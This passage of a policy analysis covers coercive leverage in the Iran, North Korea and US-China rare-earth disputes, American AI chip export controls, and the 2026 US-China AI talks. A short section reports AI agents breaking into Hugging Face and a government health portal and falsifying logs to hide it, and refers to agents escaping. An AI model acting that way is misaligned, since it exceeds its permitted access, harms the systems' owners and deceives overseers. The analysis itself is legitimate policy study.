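Counter-leverage should help bargaining in one way, because a coercer that knows the target can resume its own pressure has more reason to keep its promises, which lowers *q*. But the coercer then has to trust the target to keep its promises too, and it may see the new plant as proof that the target was never sincere.

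### Iran's centrifuges

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency recorded the growth of Iran's programme in detail. The weights given here include only the uranium, not the fluorine in the gas that centrifuges use.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | Highest enrichment | Stock of enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | About 160 | None | None |
| November 2013 | About 19,000, roughly half of them running | Nearly 20% | About 4,800 kg at up to 5% and 130 kg at nearly 20% |
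| Early 2016, under the nuclear deal | About 6,100, of which 5,060 were enriching | 3.67% | At most about 200 kg |
| June 2025 | Roughly 20,000, most of them faster models | 60% | About 9,900 kg, including 441 kg at 60% |

Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% in February 2010, a few months after the plan to swap its uranium for reactor fuel failed. It said it now had to make the fuel itself. The Tehran reactor did need fuel, but enriching to 20% is also about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade.

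Iran's later behaviour suggests that it saw its uranium enriched to 20% partly as a bargaining chip. It turned much of the gas into a solid form for reactor fuel and kept the rest below the amount that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had called a red line in 2012. A government that wanted a bomb but feared an air strike might have done the same. However, Iran gave up its whole stock of 20% gas in the 2013 interim deal, and it fought much harder to keep its centrifuges.

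Expanding its enrichment program seems to have won Iran better terms. The United States wanted no enrichment when Iran had 160 centrifuges, but accepted enrichment when Iran had 19,000. The expansion also brought on the sanctions that badly damaged Iran's economy.

Iran tried to build leverage again after the United States left the nuclear deal. From May 2019 it announced a new breach about every 60 days and said each was reversible, as a government might if it wanted something in return for stopping. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching uranium to 60%, a level that power stations don't use. Its stock of 60% uranium grew from about 18 kg in November 2021 to 122 kg in August 2023. The International Atomic Energy Agency considers about 42 kg enough for one bomb if enriched further.

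Iran seems to have been willing to trade. In mid-2023, while Washington was arranging a prisoner exchange and the release of $6 billion in frozen Iranian money, Iran cut its output of 60% uranium from about 9 kg a month to 3 kg. Washington blocked the money again after Hamas attacked Israel that October, and by the end of November output was back at 9 kg a month. Neither government acknowledged a nuclear bargain, so the timing is the only evidence of one.

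In November 2024 Iran offered to cap its stock of 60% enriched uranium at about 185 kg if the IAEA's board did not censure it. Western governments treated the offer as a last-minute manoeuvre, and the board censured Iran. Iran then raised output at its Fordow plant from less than 5 kg a month to more than 34 kg. By the time Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran had enough 60% uranium for about ten bombs. Iran may have meant to exchange this stock for sanctions relief, but it had become Israel's main argument for war.

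### North Korea's tests and the talks around them

| Nuclear test | Contact beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Talks stalled over the money in Macau | Talks resumed in December; agreement in February 2007 |
| 25 May 2009 | President Obama had offered to talk to hostile governments | New sanctions; no agreement until February 2012 |
| 12 February 2013 | The 2012 agreement had collapsed | New sanctions |
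| 6 January 2016 | A year earlier, North Korea had offered to suspend tests if the United States suspended exercises with South Korea; Washington refused | New sanctions |
| 9 September 2016 | No serious talks | New sanctions |
| 3 September 2017 | South Korea had proposed military talks in July | New sanctions; Singapore summit in June 2018 |

Only two of North Korea's six nuclear tests were followed within a year by an agreement or a summit, and other factors help explain both outcomes. In 2007 Washington promised to return North Korean funds frozen in Macau, and in 2018 the American and South Korean presidents both wanted to meet Kim Jong Un. The 2009 test is especially hard to explain as an attempt to get talks, because a new American president was already offering them.

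North Korea also had technical reasons to test. Its first bomb had a yield of less than a kiloton, apparently far below what its designers had planned, while most estimates for the 2017 test are well above 100 kilotons. North Korea couldn't give up the knowledge it gained from testing even if it wanted to.

North Korea has several times used a pause in testing to bargain for concessions. In August 1998 it fired a rocket over Japan. A year later it agreed to suspend long-range missile tests while talks continued, and President Clinton eased some trade sanctions. In a 2012 agreement, the United States offered food aid in return for a pause in tests and in enrichment at Yongbyon, but North Korea launched another rocket about six weeks later. In 2018 North Korea stopped testing, and President Trump suspended large exercises with South Korea.

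A state can easily trade a pause in its weapons program for concessions, because both sides can see whether the pause holds and the state gives up nothing it already has. But because the state keeps what it has built, the other side gains little that lasts. At the Hanoi summit, Kim Jong Un was willing to trade the Yongbyon complex but not his finished weapons.

### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into strong magnets for motors and weapons. Other countries have deposits, but China dominates the difficult processing. On 4 April 2025, China responded to Trump's tariff increases by requiring special licences to export seven of the metals, as well as magnets used in cars, energy and defence, according to CSIS's *The Consequences of China’s New Rare Earths Export Restrictions*. The rules applied to every country. *Snapshot of China’s critical mineral export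 controls* reports that American, Japanese and South Korean carmakers warned Trump on 9 May that factories could close.

Washington complained that China was slow to issue the licences, and it restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July, after China agreed to issue the licences faster.

The next round began when the US Affiliates Rule came into force on 29 September (DLA Piper, *US trade deal with China update*, 2025). The rule extended export restrictions on listed foreign companies to any firm at least half owned by those companies. On 9 October China announced a much wider set of controls, which added five more rare earths, processing equipment, battery materials and industrial diamonds.

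The most ambitious part of China's export rules covered goods made in other countries. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), translated by the American research centre CSET, foreign firms would need Chinese permission to export certain items if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the items' value. China would in principle refuse permission for foreign military users, and for firms at least half owned by companies on its own lists. Mondaq notes that this was China's first use of legal tools that the United States had long applied to semiconductors.

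Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The main exchanges, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and later Chinese notices describe them, were:

| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Suspended the October controls for a year | Suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year |
| Suspended its tariffs and other retaliation since March 2025 | Took 10 percentage points off its fentanyl tariffs and dropped the 100% threat |
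| Suspended its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended penalties on Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for a year |

China also promised to buy soybeans and to restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

China's October controls were close to a pure bargaining chip. Most of the rules for foreign-made goods were not due to start until 1 December, so China gave up a restriction it had barely used and got the suspension of an American rule already in force. The refusal to supply foreign armies looks more like denial than bargaining. After Busan, when China suspended its 2024 mineral ban, it kept a separate ban on sales to the American military.

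China also kept the licensing requirements it introduced in April. The White House announced that China would issue general licences, which it described as the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023, but China Briefing's *How Will China’s Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025) noted that Beijing had not confirmed this. Each government could therefore believe it was keeping the deal and accuse the other of breaking it.

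### The truce at the end of 2026

In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. Washington had considered three to six months and Beijing had wanted longer, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. The summary also cites Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, who was relaxed about the short extension because the United States could not replace Chinese rare earths in two months.

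The shortages continued because the pause had never covered the April licences. In November, yttrium, which protects turbine blades from heat, cost about 125 times as much in Europe as in China, according to Argus figures reported in Kern's *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (2026). Japan received 4,000 kg of yttrium oxide from China in September, down from 51,000 kg a year earlier. Beijing had been quarrelling with Tokyo over Taiwan since late 2025, so the drop may have little to do with Washington. By the end of September, dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, cost about 16 times as much in Europe as in China, up from about 7 times in June, according to Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026).

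The pause on China's mineral export ban was due to end on 27 November. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to AI chips abroad. China's commerce ministry said this violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. But The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported that on 24 November the ministry extended the pause to 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stressed that China had not abolished its controls.

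The next day Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could rise to 40%. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, saw the threat as leverage to secure mineral shipments and farm purchases, according to Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports that China's spokesman condemned the tariff and, in the same briefing, noted that Washington had exempted goods covered by a planned $30 billion tariff cut. He also asked for that cut to start soon.

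### When did counter-leverage lead to a bargain?

In all three cases, the target's move first made the dispute worse. Centrifuges and nuclear tests brought sanctions, and the October controls brought a threat of 100% tariffs. The claim that counter-leverage causes escalation fits the first response in each case, but the disputes then developed differently.

The United States and China reached a truce about a month after the Affiliates Rule, although each accused the other of bad faith, so suspicion alone evidently doesn't prevent a deal. Both governments were facing immediate economic losses, both could suspend most of their measures by executive order, and neither had to give up anything it couldn't restore. The ability to retaliate probably also helps sustain the truce. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in a report carried by NDTV that reimposing rare-earth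 controls would wreck the truce. But China's restraint may have another cause. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said in The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026) that Xi wants stable relations before the Communist Party congress in October 2027.

Iran's uranium enrichment gave it leverage in 2013, when Washington offered terms that let it keep enriching, but that leverage failed in 2025. By then its uranium stock was much closer to weapons grade, and Israel and the United States thought they could destroy much of the programme by force. Force is a less realistic response to China or North Korea, since attacking China to free up magnet exports would be absurd and attacking North Korea would put Seoul at risk. Building a weapon as leverage seems most dangerous for a state while the weapon is unfinished and its enemies still think they can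 stop it. Once the weapon is finished, the state is safer but has less reason to give it up in a deal.

The two kinds of leverage also change differently over time. Iran's growing uranium stockpile increasingly alarmed its enemies and gave them a reason to act early. China's hold on rare earths should weaken as high prices bring in new suppliers, though slowly. The Australian company Lynas doesn't expect to produce yttrium in Malaysia until 2028. From January 2027, the Pentagon will no longer be allowed to buy the main types of rare-earth magnet if they contain Chinese material. China therefore has a reason to trade its leverage while it still has value, and the United States has a reason to keep extensions short.

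The Busan truce is good evidence that two governments can agree to ease pressure on each other. It is much weaker evidence about arms control, because they mostly suspended penalties they had imposed or threatened in the previous year, and neither accepted a limit on its own weapons.

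## Do American chip controls give Washington bargaining leverage over AI?

The truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan left most American restrictions on AI chips in place. If Washington wants China to accept limits on AI, these restrictions are the obvious thing to bargain with, provided China badly wants the chips and doesn't expect to get them anyway.

### From the 2022 rule to overseas data centres

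In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled chip exports to much of the world, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy and began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case. On 16 November 2026 it restricted chips in overseas data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750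 H100 or H200 chips, a small cluster by the standards of leading AI companies. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

The US government has described its aims fairly consistently. BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), it said the 2024 rules would "further impair" China's ability to make them. Even when it eased sales of the H200, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS cited the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority". It said the November rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

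Like CoCom's, these aims are to deny technology to a rival. None of them includes a step China could take on its own AI systems to get the controls lifted.

### What Washington has traded so far

Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration appears to have offered publicly to relax the chip controls in return for limits on AI. Either may have raised the idea in private. But the Trump administration has eased technology controls for other things:

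| Date | What Washington eased | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Its restriction on chip-design software | Faster Chinese licences for rare earths |
| August 2025 | Sales of lower-end AI chips, such as Nvidia's H20 | 15% of the revenue |
| October 2025 | The Affiliates Rule, for a year | A pause in China's newest mineral controls |
| December 2025 | Sales of the more powerful H200 | 25% of the revenue |

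The revenue shares came from American chip companies, so China gave up nothing in those two cases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), a Bloomberg report, also describes a tacit understanding under which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals.

The controls are therefore tradeable, and China has made concessions in return for American restraint, though on minerals rather than AI. If Washington now asked for limits on AI in return for the same restraint, Beijing could reasonably say that it had already made concessions for it.

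Chip sales don't seem to have been part of the deal when Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

### How much do the controls hurt?

The best evidence that the chip controls hurt Chinese companies is how hard those companies have worked to get round them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

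Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. If that is right, almost 40% of that computing power depends on routes Washington is now trying to close. Chinese companies would lose less than that, because they can still rent chips inside the United States and the rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies also have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule won't take full effect until about mid-February 2027.

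Investors expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. The day after it came out, shares in the developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%, while those of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9%.

Chinese models are still behind in at least some respects. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The evaluators also asked models to exploit 41 known software flaws. The best closed models could run arbitrary code in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

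That test covered hacking, and Chinese models may be closer to American ones in other fields. It also doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused, a problem shared by estimates of the CoCom embargo's effect. The United States has other advantages, and Chinese developers have had a good deal of American hardware. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering*, write that American chips helped Chinese developers catch up.

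The H200, the best chip that China can buy under licence, is the weakest evidence for leverage. In spring 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no sales were final and that Chinese policy was an impediment, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times. In November Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

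Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips abroad while H200 orders were few, so they evidently still wanted the hardware. Orders were more likely low because the government was discouraging purchases at home than because American chips were no longer worth much to China. Washington's leverage depends on how much Beijing values access to the chips, and Beijing may value it much less than ByteDance does.

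### Why a future offer may be worth less

Suppose full access to the best American chips would be worth 10 to Beijing today, but Beijing sees a 50% chance that Washington would cut it off again. An offer of access is then worth 5, so Beijing would accept it in exchange for a limit on AI that sets China back by 4. If Chinese chips improve until full access to American ones is worth only 6, the same offer is worth 3 and Beijing refuses.

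The controls encourage this substitution. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. They guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, and every new restriction makes depending on American supply look riskier. Lifting the controls could even harm Beijing's plans by taking those customers away. Bessent made a similar point about the H20 in August 2025, suggesting that China was worried about Nvidia's chips becoming the standard there (Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent* (2025)).

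How fast the offer loses value depends on Chinese chip production. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China's priority was to wean itself off the United States within two to three years, but China may miss that goal. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", though he was defending the administration's policy and gave no figures. If American chips improve faster than Chinese ones, access to them could become more valuable. Washington's leverage may not shrink, but holding the controls in reserve for a deal in the 2030s would be risky.

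### Would Washington keep the controls on?

China has little reason to make concessions for chips that it may get by waiting. In the second half of 2025 Washington agreed to let it buy the H20 and then the H200 without asking for any limit on AI. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* calls the administration's approach "erratic" and "deal-driven".

Enforcement has also been uneven. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Bessent complained that the department had been late to restrict exports to the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The department issued the November rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council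 had directed and written it.

That rule also seems to have had more to do with American politics than with anything China had done. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia and a prominent opponent of chip controls, had resigned days earlier over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said the controversy had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If he is right, Washington issued a rule it could have used as a threat to back a demand about AI. It can still bargain over individual licences, because BIS will review applications case by case.

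Congress is more consistently committed to the controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to restrict remote access to chips, and senators have proposed to let Congress review licences for advanced chips and to make allies match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said in a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV that Democrats would press for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

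Such laws would make it harder for China to wait for the controls to lapse, but also harder for a president to promise relief, as Obama found with Iran. At present the president can offer relief more easily. BIS, for example, eased the H200 policy without advance notice or public comment. But a later president could reverse such a change just as easily.

### How much will Beijing bear?

China has shown that it will go without useful chips. In 2025 its internet regulator repeatedly told companies not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Mark MacCarthy argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026) that Chinese authorities know they will lag in training AI models for a time and prefer that to depending permanently on the United States.

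Beijing is less relaxed about new restrictions. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Bloomberg that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except Taiwan. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at Natixis, said China needed to stop "this spiral". Even so, Beijing kept its minerals ban on hold after the November rule.

Washington therefore probably has more leverage from restrictions it could still impose than from offering chips that Beijing has told companies to avoid. A promise not to impose new restrictions is also easier for Beijing to accept, because it doesn't require Chinese companies to depend on American chips again.

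### Using the controls to get an agreement

Some writers want to use the controls to get an agreement. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, say China won't accept a deal to slow AI development if it would be left permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle trade unless China accepts a deal that binds both countries. Such a deal would at least offer China something better than continued pressure, because its rival would slow down too. The INF Treaty rested on a similar exchange.

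Others would build the agreement on the chip controls. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would certify that a country regulates its most advanced AI properly, and only certified countries could import the best chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and inspectors would randomly check where chips were. Belfield thinks this is feasible because so few companies make the chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

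The plan's incentive is access to imported chips, so it suits countries that can't make their own. As China's domestic chips improve, it would have less reason to join, and inspectors who tracked only imports would miss those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers making shared export controls part of an agreement, but finds them hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the deal.

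The current controls don't provide the verification that such an agreement would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they assume someone can check how buyers use chips, spot diversion through third countries and stop remote access, but provide no means of doing so. The November rule fills a little of this gap by requiring data centres to identify their customers' ultimate owners and some exporters to report monthly on what they ship and to whom. But these records would serve Washington, and China would presumably want equivalent information about American data centres.

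### Keeping the controls as denial

Opponents of bargaining away the controls argue that they slow a rival whose promises nobody can check. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said of China, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). When Trump allowed sales of the H20 chip, officials from his first administration called the decision "a strategic misstep", Phenomenal World (2025) reported.

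The Kimi K3 results are probably the best evidence for this view. If a lack of chips helps keep Chinese models from matching the best American ones at hacking, the controls give defenders more time to fix their systems. Moonshot also published K3's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Washington can't take chips back once it has shipped them to China, whereas China could abandon a limit on AI at any time.

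However, denial also has limits. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls may slow the training of later models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from releasing one it has already trained. If the controls delay China by only a few years, they are less useful both for denial and for bargaining. And Sacks's objection applies to any AI agreement with China, whatever Washington concedes, so better verification would weaken the objection considerably.

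### Do the controls drive China away?

At the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation quickly turned the conversation to export controls, according to four people who attended (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Before the talks resumed in 2026, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that they could become another attempt at containment (The Korea Times, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, 2026).

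This is good evidence that the controls make China suspicious, but the controls haven't kept China from talking. MacCarthy, who thinks they only speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, correctly predicted that tighter controls would not end the dialogue. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI three days after BIS released the November rule.

The controls may do more harm by making China less interested in limits. Kyle Chan, in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies have too little computing power to expect AI to start rapidly improving itself soon, and that policymakers seem to agree. They are trying to catch up and see no emergency that justifies slowing down. If Chan is right, a shortage of chips makes American chips more valuable to China but also makes the danger an agreement would address seem further away.

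## Did pressure bring about the US–China AI talks, and can it carry them further?

China agreed to talk about AI while the United States was tightening its chip controls, and agreed again after Washington had eased them. The two governments have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Apparently, they have also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. Neither has accepted a limit on the AI systems it develops.

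### From Geneva to Shenzhen

President Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. But when officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. That November, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found it wasn't particularly interested.

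The Trump administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026. Just before Trump visited Beijing in May, one of his officials said the White House wanted to start discussing a channel for communication on AI. Economic officials from the two countries discussed the idea on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular trade consultations.

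Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced their understanding on military AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the summit contains it, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. Bessent gave two versions of it, saying that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and also that no "major military operation" would start without a human. A drone that chose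 its own target mid-battle might break the first rule but not the second.

China's state news agency described Xi's remarks more generally, as a call to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported that Trump said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but hadn't discussed definitions.

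The two governments had scheduled the next formal round for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

### Did chip controls bring China to the table?

If chip controls had brought about the talks, progress should have followed tighter controls, or an American offer to relax them. The dates show no such pattern:

| Date | Step in the AI talks | American chip controls |
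|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi discuss AI at Woodside | Tightened a month earlier |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Tight |
| November 2024 | Understanding on nuclear weapons | Tight, and tightened again the next month |
| 2025 | Apparently none | Eased from the summer |
| September 2026 | Incident channel and regular dialogue | Looser than in 2024 |
| November 2026 | Reported understanding on military decisions | Tightened three days earlier |

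Xi had wanted a channel for AI talks since 2023, but the Trump administration had little interest in one until 2026, when it proposed one. Chip controls put pressure on China, so they can't explain why Washington changed its mind.

The chip controls did give Beijing a reason to attend the talks. Chinese officials raised them in Geneva, and relaxing them was among Xi's top requests in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). But China agreed to the incident channel without any announced relief from the controls, so it evidently didn't make relief a condition of agreeing.

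Human control of AI was on the agenda before the new restrictions on overseas data centres. Six days before the new rule, Bessent said he expected to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Looking only at November could therefore give the restrictions too much credit.

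The controls may also have worked slowly, as the Soviet embargo might have, by making China afraid of falling behind. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Leaders of Chinese laboratories had complained for months that they lacked computing power. But a government afraid of falling behind would have reason to ask the United States to slow down, and China hasn't publicly done so in these talks.

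### The trade truce and the summits

The trade truce provided a channel for the AI talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led both the trade negotiations and the first AI dialogue. The same September round extended the truce and created a working group on farm trade, which met in Beijing a few days after the Shenzhen summit, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU celebran en Pekín la primera reunión de su grupo* (2026).

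The truce doesn't explain why the two governments started talking about AI, though. It began in October 2025, and they held no AI dialogue for nearly a year after that. They had also reached the nuclear understanding in 2024 without a truce. The easing of chip controls in 2025 may have improved the mood, but China had been willing to talk before then.

The leaders had their own reasons to want something to announce. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and expected to meet again in December. An agreement to exchange warnings is useful for a summit because it sounds important and requires little of either country's companies. In the week of his September meeting with Xi, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the meeting, he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." Bessent had by then proposed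 the notification system.

Xi could use the talks to present China as a responsible power. In July China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the early 1990s partly out of concern for its standing, and that concern may have mattered here too.

But when Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, they had similar reasons to want an announcement, and they announced nothing comparable on AI.

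### Alarm over Mythos and runaway agents

Between Busan and the Beijing summit in May, Anthropic introduced Mythos, which can break into computer systems by exploiting flaws in their software. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over the model had prompted the new talks about a channel. Sullivan, who had watched the administration ignore the subject for more than a year, said everything had changed "in the past few weeks".

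More alarming events followed. In July nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. The White House hadn't decided in May what its proposed channel would look like, but by September it was proposing notification of AI incidents that threatened national security.

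Alarm therefore explains both when Washington acted and what it asked for. It is harder to tell how alarmed Beijing was. Sullivan thought Chinese officials had regarded loss of control over AI as abstract, and the agents that escaped in 2026 were American. Beijing may simply want to know quickly if an American system accidentally attacks a Chinese hospital. It could want that without believing its own systems are about to escape, or that anyone should slow down.

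Most likely, fear made Washington want a channel that Beijing had long been willing to discuss, and the trade talks and summits made it easier to agree on one. Chip pressure seems to have mattered much less. Records of Xi's private discussions could change this judgement, especially if they showed that he saw the channel as a step towards getting chips.

### The hotline of 1963

Some people have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was a teletype line for written messages. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct line. People had suggested such a link before the crisis, just as Xi had wanted an AI channel before Mythos, but the crisis made it urgent. The Western technology embargo stayed in place throughout.

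Less than seven weeks after agreeing to the hotline, which placed no limit on weapons, the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Fear, along with public anger about radioactive fallout, helped move the superpowers from a communications link to an arms limit, but only one they could verify.

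An AI channel will be harder to run because a government knows when it has launched a missile, but a company may know that its AI agent has escaped long before its government does. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

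The Cuban crisis also made both leaders fear the same danger at the same time. The incidents of 2026 didn't bring the United States and China close to war, so they may not have made the two governments want further agreements as strongly.

### China's proposals for shared terms

After the September talks, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster set out what the next round might cover. The article, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cited people involved on the Chinese side and suggested three lines of work:

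- a common way to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and what behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control;
- rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if a government doesn't report;
- a wider discussion that gives China a full role and hears from more countries.

The first two would fill the gaps that Berkowitz identified in the September agreement. They would also help avoid a problem from the 1990s, when Washington and Beijing could disagree about whether China had kept a promise because they understood its words differently. At present the governments don't use the same name for the technology. The White House said both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but days later China was still referring to a dialogue on AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing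 to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The third suggestion will be harder for Washington to accept, because Trump opposes international regulation of AI. The account also wrote that incident reporting must not rest on verbal promises, a sensible standard that the Shenzhen understanding doesn't meet.

### Why each side suspects a trap

Sullivan's remark that Beijing sees American proposals for limits as a trap makes sense because the United States is ahead in AI. If the leader asks a rival to stop, the rival may reasonably suspect that the leader wants to stay ahead, especially when the leader is also withholding the hardware the rival needs to catch up. Chinese officials also doubted that runaway AI was a practical danger, so they had less reason to believe that Washington was asking for limits out of fear of it.

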